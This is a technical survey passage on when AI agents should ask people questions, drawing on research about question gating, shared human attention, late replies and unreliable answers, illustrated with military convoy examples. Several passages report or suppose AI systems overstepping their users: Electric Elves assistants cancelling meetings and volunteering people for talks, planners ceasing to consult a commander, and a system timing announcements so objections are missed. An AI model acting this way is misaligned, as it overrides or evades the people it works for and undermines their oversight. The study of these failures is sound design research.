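A cap limits how many questions an agent asks, but the agent can still waste them. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model review each optional question before sending it, using a stored record of everything the customer had said. The model could approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the agent already had the answer or could look it up.

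With the same caps, this reduced attention use by a further 13% and lowered reward by less than one point. It removed 20% of the questions with low value scores and only 5% of those with high ones. When the model reviewed questions without the record of past answers, it removed good and bad questions at similar rates, and reward was slightly lower than for capped agents that used the same amount of attention.

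Even with the record, the review sometimes treated a fact as if it settled a preference. In the online shop, it often blocked a question about the customer's choice because the product page listed the options. Requiring a specific reason for every block raised reward in the shop by 5.2 points on three models. In early tests, the same rule seemed to make the retail agents perform worse, so it may need adjusting for each task.

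### Why one version of EVOI did badly

Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate adapted from the EVOI method of Dong and colleagues. In customer service, the gate did not reduce attention cost, which was 30.7 on a hundred-point scale, compared with 29.5 for agents that asked freely. This seems to conflict with the original results, in which the method usually matched or beat well-tuned alternatives.

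Dong and colleagues estimate how much an answer would improve the final action, using a list of possible actions and questions with a fixed set of answers. The adapted gate has no such list and instead estimates how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. It allows the question if the expected rise is more than 0.27. This rise equals the expected value of information (EVOI) only when a right interpretation scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0.

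In the supply convoy example, the adapted gate would ask which of the eight relief agencies will unload the trucks, because the answer raises the highest probability from 0.125 to 1, even though it doesn't affect the route. The gate would not ask whether the governor stayed for dinner, because that answer raises the highest probability only from 0.70 to an average of 0.81, although it is worth 1.32 to the convoy.

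The gate was also easy to get past. It did not review confirmations or suggestions, and in three of the four settings it let a rejected question through after two failed revisions. When Zhang and colleagues closed these gaps and raised the threshold, three GPT models asked far fewer questions. But they still scored 3 to 4 points lower than capped agents that had no gate and took up the same amount of the person's attention, so the gate was letting through poor questions as well as too many.

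Zhang and colleagues say their experiment doesn't evaluate the original method in its original setting, and the two results are compatible. EVOI needs a way to score actions, which an open-ended conversation with a customer doesn't provide. A planning system that can score its plans with a solver is closer to the original setting, at least for questions about routes and trucks.

### Many agents, one person

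A separate budget for each agent does little for a person who is responsible for many of them. *Jagarin* (2026), a design for personal agents on phones, gives the example of twenty institutions whose agents each decide independently when to interrupt the same user. If each agent may ask one question a day, the user could still get twenty.

Setting one price per question for all twenty agents is better than capping each agent separately, because agents with valuable questions can ask more and the rest can ask few or none. Weitzman found that prices gain an advantage over limits as the number of independent producers grows. But a common price does not stop ten agents from asking at once during a crisis, so the system still needs a way to decide which agent goes first.

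Grouping questions can reduce the number of interruptions, although *Calm Agent* (2026) warns that it can delay urgent decisions. If an extra interruption does 1 unit of harm and each hour of delay does 0.25, the system can hold a question for up to four hours to send it with another. If each hour of delay does 4 units of harm, the system should hold the question for no more than 15 minutes.

### Search, ask or keep working

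Wang and colleagues model several agents that each lack one fact and share one person. In every period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the fact. It can also send the person a question, which stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the fact and withdraws it. The agent can keep working or searching in the meantime. The person is available with probability $a$ in each period and can answer one question at a time.

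Each failed search makes another search less worthwhile. In the earlier example, the fact has a 0.6 chance of being on file, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The chance that the next search succeeds falls from 0.30 to 0.21 after one failure and to 0.14 after two.

If an agent has already asked and has no other work, it should search again while the person is unavailable as long as

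$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $q(k)$ is the chance of success after $k$ failures, $\eta$ is the cost of the person's time to answer, $w$ is the loss per period of delay, and $c$ is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the person from answering and saves the agent an average wait of $1/a$ periods. With $\eta = w = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, success saves 3 units. If a search costs 0.1, it is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 3.3%, which means giving up after five failures.

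The right time to send the question depends mainly on how much harm the notification does. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if that harm is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner instead of searching the files first. A planning agent that still has fuel loads to calculate can ask about the road and do the calculations while it waits, but searching would delay them. If it has nothing else to do, it loses less by trying the files first.

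A system that can withdraw its questions also tends to ask them earlier. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, allowing withdrawal reduced the total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%. The saving is so small that if the designer has underestimated the cost of the person's attention, withdrawable questions could easily make the person worse off.

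### Why agents cannot be ranked one at a time

The obvious way to share a person is to score each waiting question and answer the highest first. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) do this for human operators who help stuck robots. They score each robot by the largest penalty for using an operator at which help would still be worthwhile, then send operators to the robots with the highest scores. In simulations this came close to the best possible policy, and the computation grew only in proportion to the number of robots.

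Wang and colleagues prove that when agents can also search for answers, no score calculated separately for each task can always pick the right question. Suppose a commander can answer one question an hour. Agent A is planning an evacuation and loses 4 per hour of delay, agent B is planning a fuel delivery and loses 1, and agent C is preparing a report and loses 0.5. One search shows whether an answer is on file. The chance that it is on file is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. While the commander answers one agent, the others search if they can. The table gives the expected loss after the first hour, ignoring small penalties for searches and answers.

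| Agents waiting | Commander answers A first | Commander answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 1.85 | 1.63 |

With only A and B waiting, A should go first, because it is so urgent that a 25% chance of A waiting another hour is worse than a 90% chance of B doing so. When C joins the queue, B should go first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. Answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting for the commander. If B goes first, A will probably find its own answer, leaving only C.

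Such reversals are rare. In a test of 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task changed which of the other two should go first in 2% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A simple ranking will usually give the right order, so most of the benefit from coordination must come from something other than handling these reversals.

### Pricing the delay between pairs

Wang and colleagues' own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, works out how much each pair of tasks delays each other. Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it had a person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they shared one. The price of sharing and the estimated cost of all the tasks are

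$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j, \qquad \hat V = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} \Delta_{ij}.$$

Suppose two tasks each need an answer before they can proceed, from a person who is available half the time. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 on one task and 1 on the other. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds an average loss of 2. In every period, the policy compares the possible combinations of searching, working and asking, and picks the one with the lowest sum of immediate loss and estimated future loss.

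The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain open. In the example with A, B and C, the first answer leaves at most two open, so the policy correctly puts B ahead of A. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is within a factor of two of the optimum when no search can succeed any more.

On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, it cost 0.07% more than the best possible policy on average and 1.87% more in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question without searching, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

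These common rules are easy to beat. A policy that made the best decision for each agent as if it had the person to itself had a cost only 1.24% above the optimum. Most of the 18–31% saving therefore came from weighing searches against questions sensibly rather than from the pairwise prices. The prices matter more when there are many tasks. With 48 tasks, they reduced the cost by 12% compared with the policy that ignored sharing.

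In a smaller test, language-model agents chose suppliers for four purchases at a time. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11% less than the policy that ignored sharing, because a successful search also freed the person to help with another purchase. The results varied widely over the ten sets of purchases, though a calculation from the model predicted a saving of 9%. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

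### Assumptions that fail in war

Wang and colleagues assume that successful searches, like answers, are always correct. In a war, the record that leads an agent to withdraw its question may be out of date. Suppose the planning system finds a record of the governor's promise to keep the short road open, but there is a 15% chance that the promise has lapsed. The short road then has an expected loss of 1.5, and a reliable answer from the staff officer is still worth 1.5. If answering would do 1 unit of harm, the system should leave the question pending. It should withdraw a question only when the record is reliable enough to bring the question's value below the harm done by answering it.

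The model also assumes that the system knows how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave the pairwise policy an availability estimate that was 0.2 too low, its average gap from the optimum rose to 0.74%, and its worst-case gap to 10%. The simpler policy that ignored sharing then did better. Those errors were small and constant, but a jammed link could suddenly cut a commander's availability from 0.5 to 0.1, raising the penalty for sharing the commander between two blocked tasks from 2 to 10. A system that hasn't detected the drop will keep sending questions it should try to answer from the files.

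Agents in the model also cannot act on a guess. Each missing fact, however minor, holds up its task until someone finds it, and the loss from waiting grows steadily, with no deadline. A planning system should therefore drop every question worth less than the attention it needs before deciding which agent's turn it is. It also needs a default action for each remaining question, because a convoy may have to leave while the question is still in the queue.

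## Answers that come late or never

If a convoy has to leave in six hours, an officer's answer about its route can help only if it arrives before then. After that, the system will have taken its default action, and the answer can at best help the next convoy. The value of a question therefore depends on what the respondent knows and when they are likely to reply.

### Counting only the answers that arrive in time

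To extend the expected value of information (EVOI) to late answers, the system has to estimate how long the respondent will take. Let $f(t)$ be the probability density of a reply $t$ hours after the question, and $F(D)$ the chance of a reply by the deadline $D$. The net value of asking and then waiting until the deadline is

$$\int_0^D f(t)\,U_{\text{answer}}(t)\,dt \;+\; \bigl(1 - F(D)\bigr)\,U_{\text{default}}(D) \;-\; U_{\text{now}} \;-\; c.$$

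Here $U_{\text{answer}}(t)$ is the expected utility of acting on an answer that arrives at time $t$, $U_{\text{default}}(D)$ is that of taking the default action at the deadline, and $U_{\text{now}}$ is that of acting at once. The term $c$ is the utility lost by taking up the human's attention. If waiting does no harm, the default action is as good at the deadline as it is now, and the formula reduces to the EVOI multiplied by the chance of a reply in time, minus $c$.

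Which question a system should send can depend on how quickly the respondent replies. Suppose a commander's reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours. A question worth 10 if answered within 6 hours has a 39% chance of a timely answer, so its expected value is 3.9. A question worth 6 if answered within 48 hours has a 98% chance, so its expected value is 5.9. If the system can send only one, it should send the question worth 6. For a staff officer who replies in an hour on average, it should send the question worth 10. The ranking changes at a mean reply time of about six and a half hours.

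If the commander can take one question now and another in six hours, the system should ask the urgent question first. That question is worth 3.93 now and nothing in six hours, while the other question's value falls only from 5.89 to 5.82. The two are worth 9.75 in total if the urgent question goes first and 5.89 if it goes second. To decide the order, the system should compare how much value each question would lose by waiting.

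These figures assume that an answer keeps its full value until the deadline. If the value of the urgent question instead falls steadily from 10 to zero over the six hours, asking it is worth only 2.1.

An average reply time can also mislead. A minister who reads messages once a day, at 7 a.m., takes 12 hours on average to answer a message sent at a random time. But a question sent at 6 a.m. gets an answer in about an hour, while one sent at 8 a.m. waits until the next morning, which is too late if the deadline is noon the same day. For respondents like this, their schedule is more useful to the system than their average reply time.

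### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer declines while a language-model agent works. They ran four models over 6,000 times in total, using 84 of the incomplete instructions that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting details. In some runs the agent received the missing detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task. In others it had the complete instruction from the start or never received the detail. The agents could not ask questions, so the results separate the effect of timing from skill at asking.

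The score was the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, agents scored 80% when they knew the goal from the start and 40% when they never learned it. When they learned it a tenth of the way through, they scored 78%, so the answer kept 38 of the 40 percentage points it could add, or 95% of its value. The table gives this percentage for the other results. SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real software, and "inputs" are details such as which file holds the data.

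| Point at which the answer arrived | MCP-Atlas, goals | MCP-Atlas, inputs | SWE-Bench Pro, goals | SWE-Bench Pro, inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 54% | 108% | 185% |
| 30% | 25% | 12.5% | 95% | 145% |
| 50% | 10% | 12.5% | 57% | 80% |
| 70% | −2.5% | −4% | 95% | 80% |
| 90% | −2.5% | −33% | 68% | 60% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about goals are useful only very early, while answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas figures don't support the claim about inputs. By 30% of the way through, answers about inputs had lost seven-eighths of their value, and the remaining gain, from 33% to 36%, is about one case out of 28. Answers about goals helped more than answers about inputs at every point up to halfway.

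According to the abstract, an answer after the halfway point is also worse than none. The results show this clearly only for inputs on MCP-Atlas, at the 90% mark. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers about goals and inputs kept more than half their value. The samples there were small (21 cases for goals and 24 for inputs), which probably explains why some figures exceed 100%. Some repairs also took only one action on average, so all five points fell at the same moment, which would make the decline look gentler than it is.

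The explanation that Gulati and colleagues offer is more useful to a planner than any single curve. If $C(t)$ is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing detail, the value left at time $t$ is at most

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr).$$

In a set of simulated office tasks, the early steps, such as opening a browser, were the same whatever the answer. None of the work done before the 10% mark was wasted, compared with 22% of the work done before the 90% mark. A planning system can therefore start with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Loading the trucks is the same for both roads, so an answer that arrives during loading is as good as an immediate one.

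If the agent carries on with a guess instead, even a fairly prompt reply can come too late to be fully useful. Suppose a task takes ten hours at a steady pace, the value of an answer declines as it does for the MCP-Atlas goals, and the respondent takes two hours on average to reply. The reply will almost certainly arrive before the task ends, but it may keep only about half its value. Pausing the task would preserve the rest, if the delay does little harm.

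Models tend to ask late. In another 300 sessions on the office tasks, three models could ask a simulated user for the missing detail. The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. Even so, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude 50%. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about a goal would have lost about nine-tenths of its value by then. But the office tasks were so hard that the timing of such answers made no clear difference. Newer models may ask sooner.

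### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

After a system sends a question, it has to decide how long to wait for an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked on this problem with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, managed one person's meetings, meals and presentations. Its hardest regular decision was whether to tell the others that its user would be on time for a meeting. The user usually knew best, but might leave the question unanswered while colleagues waited.

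The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to ask, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time turning up to meetings because no reply came. The developers then had Friday decide for itself after five minutes, which caused different failures. One copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A copy also postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

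The replacement planned a sequence of moves, which Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, Friday might ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time, wait again, and then take the decision back. The model compares strategies using the quality of the decision the user and Friday would each make, the likelihood that the user replies by each moment, the harm done by waiting, and the harm and benefit of a postponement.

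Let $\tau$ be the time of the reply, $W(t)$ the harm done by waiting until $t$, and $Q$ the expected quality of a decision. The system should take the decision back at some point if there is a time $t$ at which

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[W(\tau) \mid \tau > t\bigr] - W(t) \;>\; Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{system}}.$$

The left side is the further harm the system expects from waiting for the reply, and the right side is how much better the person's decision would be.

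For the supply convoy, a correct answer about the governor's promise is worth 2.8 units. If replies take 12 hours on average and each hour of waiting does 0.1 units of harm, the expected further harm is 1.2, so the system should wait. If each hour does 0.3 units of harm, the expected further harm is 3.6, so the system should send the convoy by the long road at once. If reply times are exponentially distributed and harm builds at a steady rate, this comparison stays the same however long the system has waited. A system that was right to start waiting should therefore keep waiting until something else forces a decision.

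In most real cases, conditions change while the system waits. Harm may accelerate, as when a town's supplies run low. Silence may also be a sign that no reply is coming. Suppose there is an even chance that the link is jammed, and an officer with a working link replies in two hours on average. After four hours of silence, the chance that the link works has fallen from 50% to 12%. The expected wait for a reply is now much longer, so the system may do better to act without one.

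Postponing the decision helps most when the respondent is neither very quick nor very slow. Suppose the convoy could leave six hours later than planned. If replies take 12 hours on average, that option adds 0.67 to the value of asking, before subtracting the harm of the delay. If they take one hour, it adds only 0.01, because the officer will almost certainly have replied already. If they take 100 hours, it adds 0.15, because the officer probably won't reply in the extra time either. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model.

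Their estimates for meetings show how much the right strategy depends on where the user is. Users replied in about five minutes at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. The table gives the expected utility of each strategy.

| Meeting and user | Decide without asking | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then take the decision back | Ask, postpone, then take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
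| Small meeting, user at desk | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm of waiting grows exponentially, so their size means little. But waiting indefinitely was the worst choice in every case. For the large meeting, asking a user who was away was no better than deciding without them.

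Ten people used the system heavily for seven months, during which it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The planner penalized each successive postponement of the same meeting more heavily and effectively ruled out a fourth. The serious failures of the earlier version never recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions sent a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the users included all three authors, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. The planner also assumed that every reply was correct.

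As the harm of keeping colleagues waiting increased, the planner at first asked its user more often, and then less often. When a wait was very harmful, the planner decided for itself because the user might reply too slowly, even though its own decisions were poor. A military planning system built this way might stop consulting the commander in the emergencies where the commander would most want a say.

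### Choosing whom to ask

If one person is unlikely to reply in time, the system can ask someone else. Research on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label, long assumed a single expert who always answered, never made mistakes and charged the same for every answer. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) dropped all four assumptions. Its programs choose the respondent and the question together.

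Separate rules cover respondents who may refuse to answer and those who may be wrong. The rule for refusals multiplies the value of an answer by the chance of getting one, then divides by what the system has already spent trying to get it. Each refusal therefore lowers that respondent's score. The rule for wrong answers replaces the chance of getting an answer with the chance of getting a correct one.

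Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, combine the two risks. In their method, the score of asking respondent $o$ about item $x$ is

$$\hat U(x, o) = \frac{P_{\text{reply}}(x,o)\; P_{\text{correct}}(x,o)\; V(x)}{C(x,o)},$$

where $V$ is the value of the answer and $C$ its cost. The score sets the order of the questions. A planner then chooses a respondent for each one, looking ahead over possible refusals and mistakes, with a penalty for going straight back to a reluctant respondent who has just failed to reply.

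One of their tests shows why a single score should account for both refusals and mistakes. It had a reliable respondent who always replied correctly, at a cost of 1, and two others who each cost 0.01. The careless one replied half the time but was right only 1% of the time, and the silent one was right half the time but replied only 1% of the time. The rule for refusals gives the careless respondent a score 50 times that of the reliable one, and the rule for mistakes does the same for the silent respondent. The combined score is 1 for the reliable respondent and 0.5 for each of the others. In the experiments, the new method outperformed the older rules, which chose the bad respondents.

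The example is extreme, and the task was to label emails as spam or people as high earners. Someone who is wrong 99% of the time on a yes-or-no question is very informative, but the method takes each answer at face value. In simpler tests with only one kind of bad respondent, the method did about as well as the older rules or better.

A planning system also has to consider whether people can answer in the time available. Suppose the convoy leaves in six hours. The staff officer knows whether the governor made the promise, but takes 12 hours on average to reply. A liaison officer in the district replies within an hour 90% of the time and otherwise never replies, and knows the answer in only half of the cases where a reply comes. Interrupting the staff officer does 0.5 units of harm, and interrupting the liaison officer does 0.2.

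| Whom the system asks | Chance of an answer in time | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Staff officer only | 39% | 0.60 |
| Liaison officer only | 45% | 1.06 |
| Both at once | 67% | 1.17 |
| Liaison officer, then staff officer after an hour if necessary | 64% | 1.31 |

Asking one after the other is best here because it often avoids interrupting the staff officer. If that interruption did only 0.1 units of harm, asking both at once would be slightly better.

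These calculations depend on estimated reply rates. When the rates were unknown, Wray and Zilberstein used part of the budget for trial questions. A headquarters can't reasonably send a commander trial questions, but it could estimate reply rates from records of past messages. It also can't ask someone who replies faster when the answer requires the commander's authority.

### Sending questions in batches

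If each reply takes half a day, asking ten questions one at a time could take most of a week. Sending several at once is faster, but the system then has to choose them all before it receives any answers, so it may ask questions that an earlier answer would have made unnecessary.

In the earlier example of the governor and the mines, the two answers together are worth 1 and each question does 0.3 units of harm. Asking the questions one at a time has a net gain of 0.55. Sending both at once has a net gain of only 0.4, because half the time the question about the mines turns out to be unnecessary.

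If each reply takes 12 hours on average and the convoy leaves in 24, a single message with both questions has an 86% chance of an answer in time, for a net gain of 0.26. Asking one at a time requires two replies, which have only a 59% chance of both arriving in time, so the net gain falls to 0.16. Asking one at a time becomes better again once the deadline is more than about 35 hours away. The example assumes that the respondent answers both questions in one reply, and that a second question in the same message does as much harm as a separate one. If it does less, as seems likely, the case for sending them together is stronger.

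The system should also value a batch of questions as a whole. The question about whether the governor stayed for dinner is worth 1.32 alone, but it adds nothing to a message that includes a direct question about the promise. If the system just took the highest-scoring questions, it could fill a message with different ways of asking about the same doubt.

Conditional questions can restore some of the ability to base later questions on earlier answers, which is lost when questions are sent in a batch. The system could write, "Will the governor keep the road open? If so, have the engineers cleared it?" If the first answer is no, the officer skips the second question. This works well for one or two steps, but covering three steps with a different follow-up for each answer takes seven yes-or-no questions, and the officer has to work out which ones apply.

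For longer lists, the system could send a few questions that are useful whatever the other answers are, and choose the next batch when the replies come in. Wray and Zilberstein point out that when each answer takes a long time, as with a biological experiment, a program has time to recalculate its whole plan after every one. A system waiting overnight for a minister's reply could likewise run a calculation that would be too slow for a live conversation.

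### What silence says about the answer

When no reply comes, a system usually learns more about the respondent than about the question. In Wray and Zilberstein's model, a missing reply makes further missing replies more likely, but it isn't evidence of what the answer would have been. That assumption is right if the officer failed to reply for a reason unrelated to the governor, such as a jammed link or a long meeting. The chance that there was no promise then stays at 30%, however long the system waits.

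Silence is informative when the respondent is more likely to reply in one case than in another. The system can arrange this by asking the officer to reply only if the governor made no promise. Suppose that, when the link works, the officer would send that warning in time 80% of the time. Silence then lowers the chance of no promise from 30% to 8%, and the convoy should take the short road. If the link has only a 50% chance of working, silence lowers it to 20%. If the link is certainly down, silence leaves it at 30%, and the convoy should take the long road.

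The opposite wording is safer. If the officer is told to reply only to confirm the promise, the convoy takes the long road unless a reply arrives. A lost message then causes a needless detour instead of a stranded convoy. With an even chance that the link works, the average loss is 1.68, compared with 1.8 when the system treats silence as a sign that the road is open. However, the officer has to reply more often, because the promise is more likely than not.

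### Acting unless told otherwise

A system can also announce what it is about to do and treat silence as permission. Navies have long used a similar practice, called "command by negation" in *JP 3-32*, the US military's doctrine for joint maritime operations. Subordinate commanders take the actions their mission requires without delay and keep their superior informed, and the superior can forbid any particular action.

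*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, describes how command by veto works on a ship. Radar, aircraft and guided weapons made naval fighting too fast and too continuous for one commander to make every decision, so commanders began to delegate some decisions to trained officers. These officers announce what they intend to do and may assume approval unless the commander objects. The commander has to be in the room or on the same communication circuit. The officers work within limits set beforehand, mostly on defensive or routine actions with planned responses.

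Silence in the operations room is good evidence of consent because the commander has heard the announcement and could easily object, but an unanswered message to a headquarters behind a jammed link is not. *JP 3-32* advises commanders to plan how authority will pass down when communications fail. An officer who acts during a blackout relies on authority granted earlier, and a planning system should need such authority too.

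Whether silence is good enough evidence depends on what happens if the system is wrong. Suppose the commander would object to 20% of the system's announcements, but misses half of those. After a silence, there is an 11% chance that the commander would have objected. If the action is to move some trucks, and turning them round later would mean a loss of 1, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.11. If waiting for a definite answer would mean a loss of 0.5, the system should go ahead. If the action is irreversible and a mistake would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is 11, and the system should wait. Silence would be good enough in that case only if the commander caught at least 98% of the announcements that deserve an objection.

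The main reason to accept silence as consent only for reversible actions is that the commander may not have seen the message. A late objection still works if the trucks can turn round, so the system doesn't need to be nearly certain that the message was seen. But the action has to stay reversible long enough for the commander to read the message and object. Being able to turn a convoy back for the next hour is of little help if the commander reads messages at the end of the day.

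Naval practice draws the line somewhat differently. The article describes an air-defence system that crews can set to fire at specified kinds of threats unless a person intervenes, even though firing is irreversible. This is justified because the ship may be seconds from being hit, so doing nothing may be irreversible too, and because the commander has approved the response in advance. But the commander never delegates the use of strike weapons, such as cruise missiles, to a warfare officer. Offensive actions usually leave more time to decide, so there is less reason to proceed without an answer.

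Silence also becomes weaker evidence of consent when announcements are frequent, because a commander who receives forty a day will stop reading them closely. A system that gains by acting would even have a reason to send its announcements when the commander is least likely to object. Its operators could reduce both problems by limiting the number of announcements and counting silence as consent only after the commander's device confirms that the message was opened.

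### Choosing a default action

A good default action does little harm if it is wrong, needs no approval that the system lacks, and keeps other options open. If the two roads share their first two hours, the convoy can set off and decide at the fork. With a 12-hour average reply time, those two hours add about 0.4 to the value of the question about the governor, without delaying the convoy.

The question should state the default and the deadline, for example: "The convoy will take the long road at 10:00 unless you direct otherwise by 09:30." The commander can then see at once whether to reply. People may also adjust to the default in unplanned ways. Some users of Electric Elves started arriving a minute or two early for fear that Friday would count them as late and postpone the meeting.

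The system needs a firm rule as well as a calculation for actions that must never happen by default. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid particular actions in particular situations. For instance, some users would not let the assistant, Friday, reschedule a meeting to lunchtime. If the rules forbid every action in some situation, the planner treats that situation as forbidden and rules out any earlier step that might lead to it.

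A military planning system would need the same foresight. A convoy may need a political leader's approval to cross a ceasefire line, but reach the line without enough fuel to wait there or turn back. The system should therefore check for approval earlier and, if it hasn't arrived, hold the convoy at the last place where it can still wait or turn back.

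## Answers that are wrong or vague

A reply that arrives in time may still be wrong, and how much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the staff officer who knows about the governor's promise gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The convoy should still follow the answer, but the question is worth 2.51 instead of 2.8. For other decisions, the same error rate can make a question worthless.

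Suppose the planning system is routing a supply ship past a neutral state. By default, the ship stays out of that state's waters. The system estimates a 20% chance that an agreement it hasn't seen permits entry. Staying out needlessly means a loss of 10, because the route is longer, and entering without permission means a loss of 200. A liaison officer at the foreign ministry knows the agreement. The officer can report permission but can't grant it, so a mistaken "yes" does not make entry legal.

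If the system doesn't ask, the ship stays out and the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A perfect answer would remove that loss, so it is worth 2.

### When a "yes" is too weak to act on

If the officer is wrong 5% of the time, the system will receive a correct "yes" in 19% of cases (0.2 × 0.95) and a mistaken one in 4% (0.8 × 0.05). After a "yes", the chance that the agreement permits entry is 19 in 23, or 83%. Even then, entering has an expected loss of 35, compared with 8 for staying out. The ship should stay out whatever the officer says, so asking has no value.

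Let $p$ be the chance that the permission exists, $G$ the loss the ship avoids by using it, and $L$ the loss from entering without it. Let $m$ be the chance that the officer misses a real permission, and $f$ the chance that the officer reports one that doesn't exist. If only a "yes" could change the plan, the expected value of information (EVOI) is

$$\mathrm{EVOI} = \max\bigl\{0,\; p\,(1-m)\,G - (1-p)\,f\,L\bigr\}.$$

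If both kinds of mistake have the same error rate $e$, this comes to $2 - 162e$ for the ship, which reaches zero when $e$ is about 1.2%.

| Error rate | Chance of permission after a "yes" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 1.19 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.38 |
| 2% | 92% | 0 |
| 5% | 83% | 0 |

For the ship, a false "yes" matters 80 times as much as a false "no". An officer who says "no" in 20% of cases where permission exists, and "yes" in 0.5% of cases where it doesn't, gives answers worth 0.8. That officer is wrong 4.4% of the time overall, but an officer who was wrong 4.4% of the time whether or not permission existed would give answers worth nothing. The response model therefore needs separate error rates for false "yes" and false "no" answers.

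Letting respondents express doubt also helps. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 60 methods for learning from people who make mistakes, get tired or disagree. Some methods accept a probability or a confidence score, or let people decline to answer. Suppose the liaison officer is certain in 80% of replies and wrong in 0.5% of those, and most of the 5% error comes from the rest. If the officer marks which replies are certain, the system can act only on a "yes" marked as certain, and the question is worth 0.95 instead of nothing. This works only if the officer is reliable when certain, and Raiffa's overconfident experts are a reason for caution.

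### Errors that repetition cures

Some mistakes happen by chance, such as when a radio message arrives garbled or someone taps the wrong button. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of error, the system can ask twice. After two "yes" answers, the chance that the agreement permits entry is 99%, so the ship should enter. The two answers are worth 1.4 together, although each is worth nothing alone.

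The system needs the second answer only if the first is "yes", because after a "no" the ship stays out regardless. It gets a first "yes" only 23% of the time, so it asks an average of 1.23 questions. If each question does 0.3 units of harm, the net gain is 1.04. A system that used myopic selection would miss this gain because it would never ask the first question.

Nowak (2009), in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, studied independent errors in longer searches, where a program uses yes-or-no questions to find the truth among many possibilities. The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a guarantee for this. If a search would take $n_0$ questions without errors, and the program asks each one $R$ times with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, it finds the truth with probability at least

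$$1 - n_0\, e^{-R\,(1/2 - \alpha)^2}.$$

For ten questions with a 5% error rate, the formula gives 35 repetitions of each to reach 99%. This bound is cautious, and a direct calculation shows that seven are enough. But seven repetitions of each would still mean 70 questions, far too many for a foreign ministry.

Nowak's own method uses fewer questions. It keeps a weight for every possibility, raises the weights of those that agree with each answer, and lowers the rest without ruling any out. It then asks a question that divides the total weight almost evenly. Answers to later, different questions can therefore expose an earlier mistake. Under certain conditions, the chance of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially with the number of questions, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

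The guarantee requires the program to assume a higher error rate than the real one, which is prudent. In the ship example, if the system assumes 1% when the true rate is 5%, it will act on a single "yes" because it calculates an expected gain of 0.38, but it will actually lose 6.1 on average. If it assumes 5% when the true rate is 1%, it only misses the gain of 0.38. EVOI is never negative when the response model is right, but a system that assumes too low an error rate can end up worse off for having asked.

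### Errors that repetition does not cure

Repeating a question doesn't help if the respondent will make the same mistake again. *Active Diagnosis under Unknown Persistent Noise* gives as examples a victim who mistakes one symptom for another and a faulty alarm. In the ship's case, the liaison officer may think the question is about the state's exclusive economic zone, where foreign ships can usually sail freely, rather than its territorial sea. The officer will then say "yes" every time, so the chance of permission is still 83% after ten answers.

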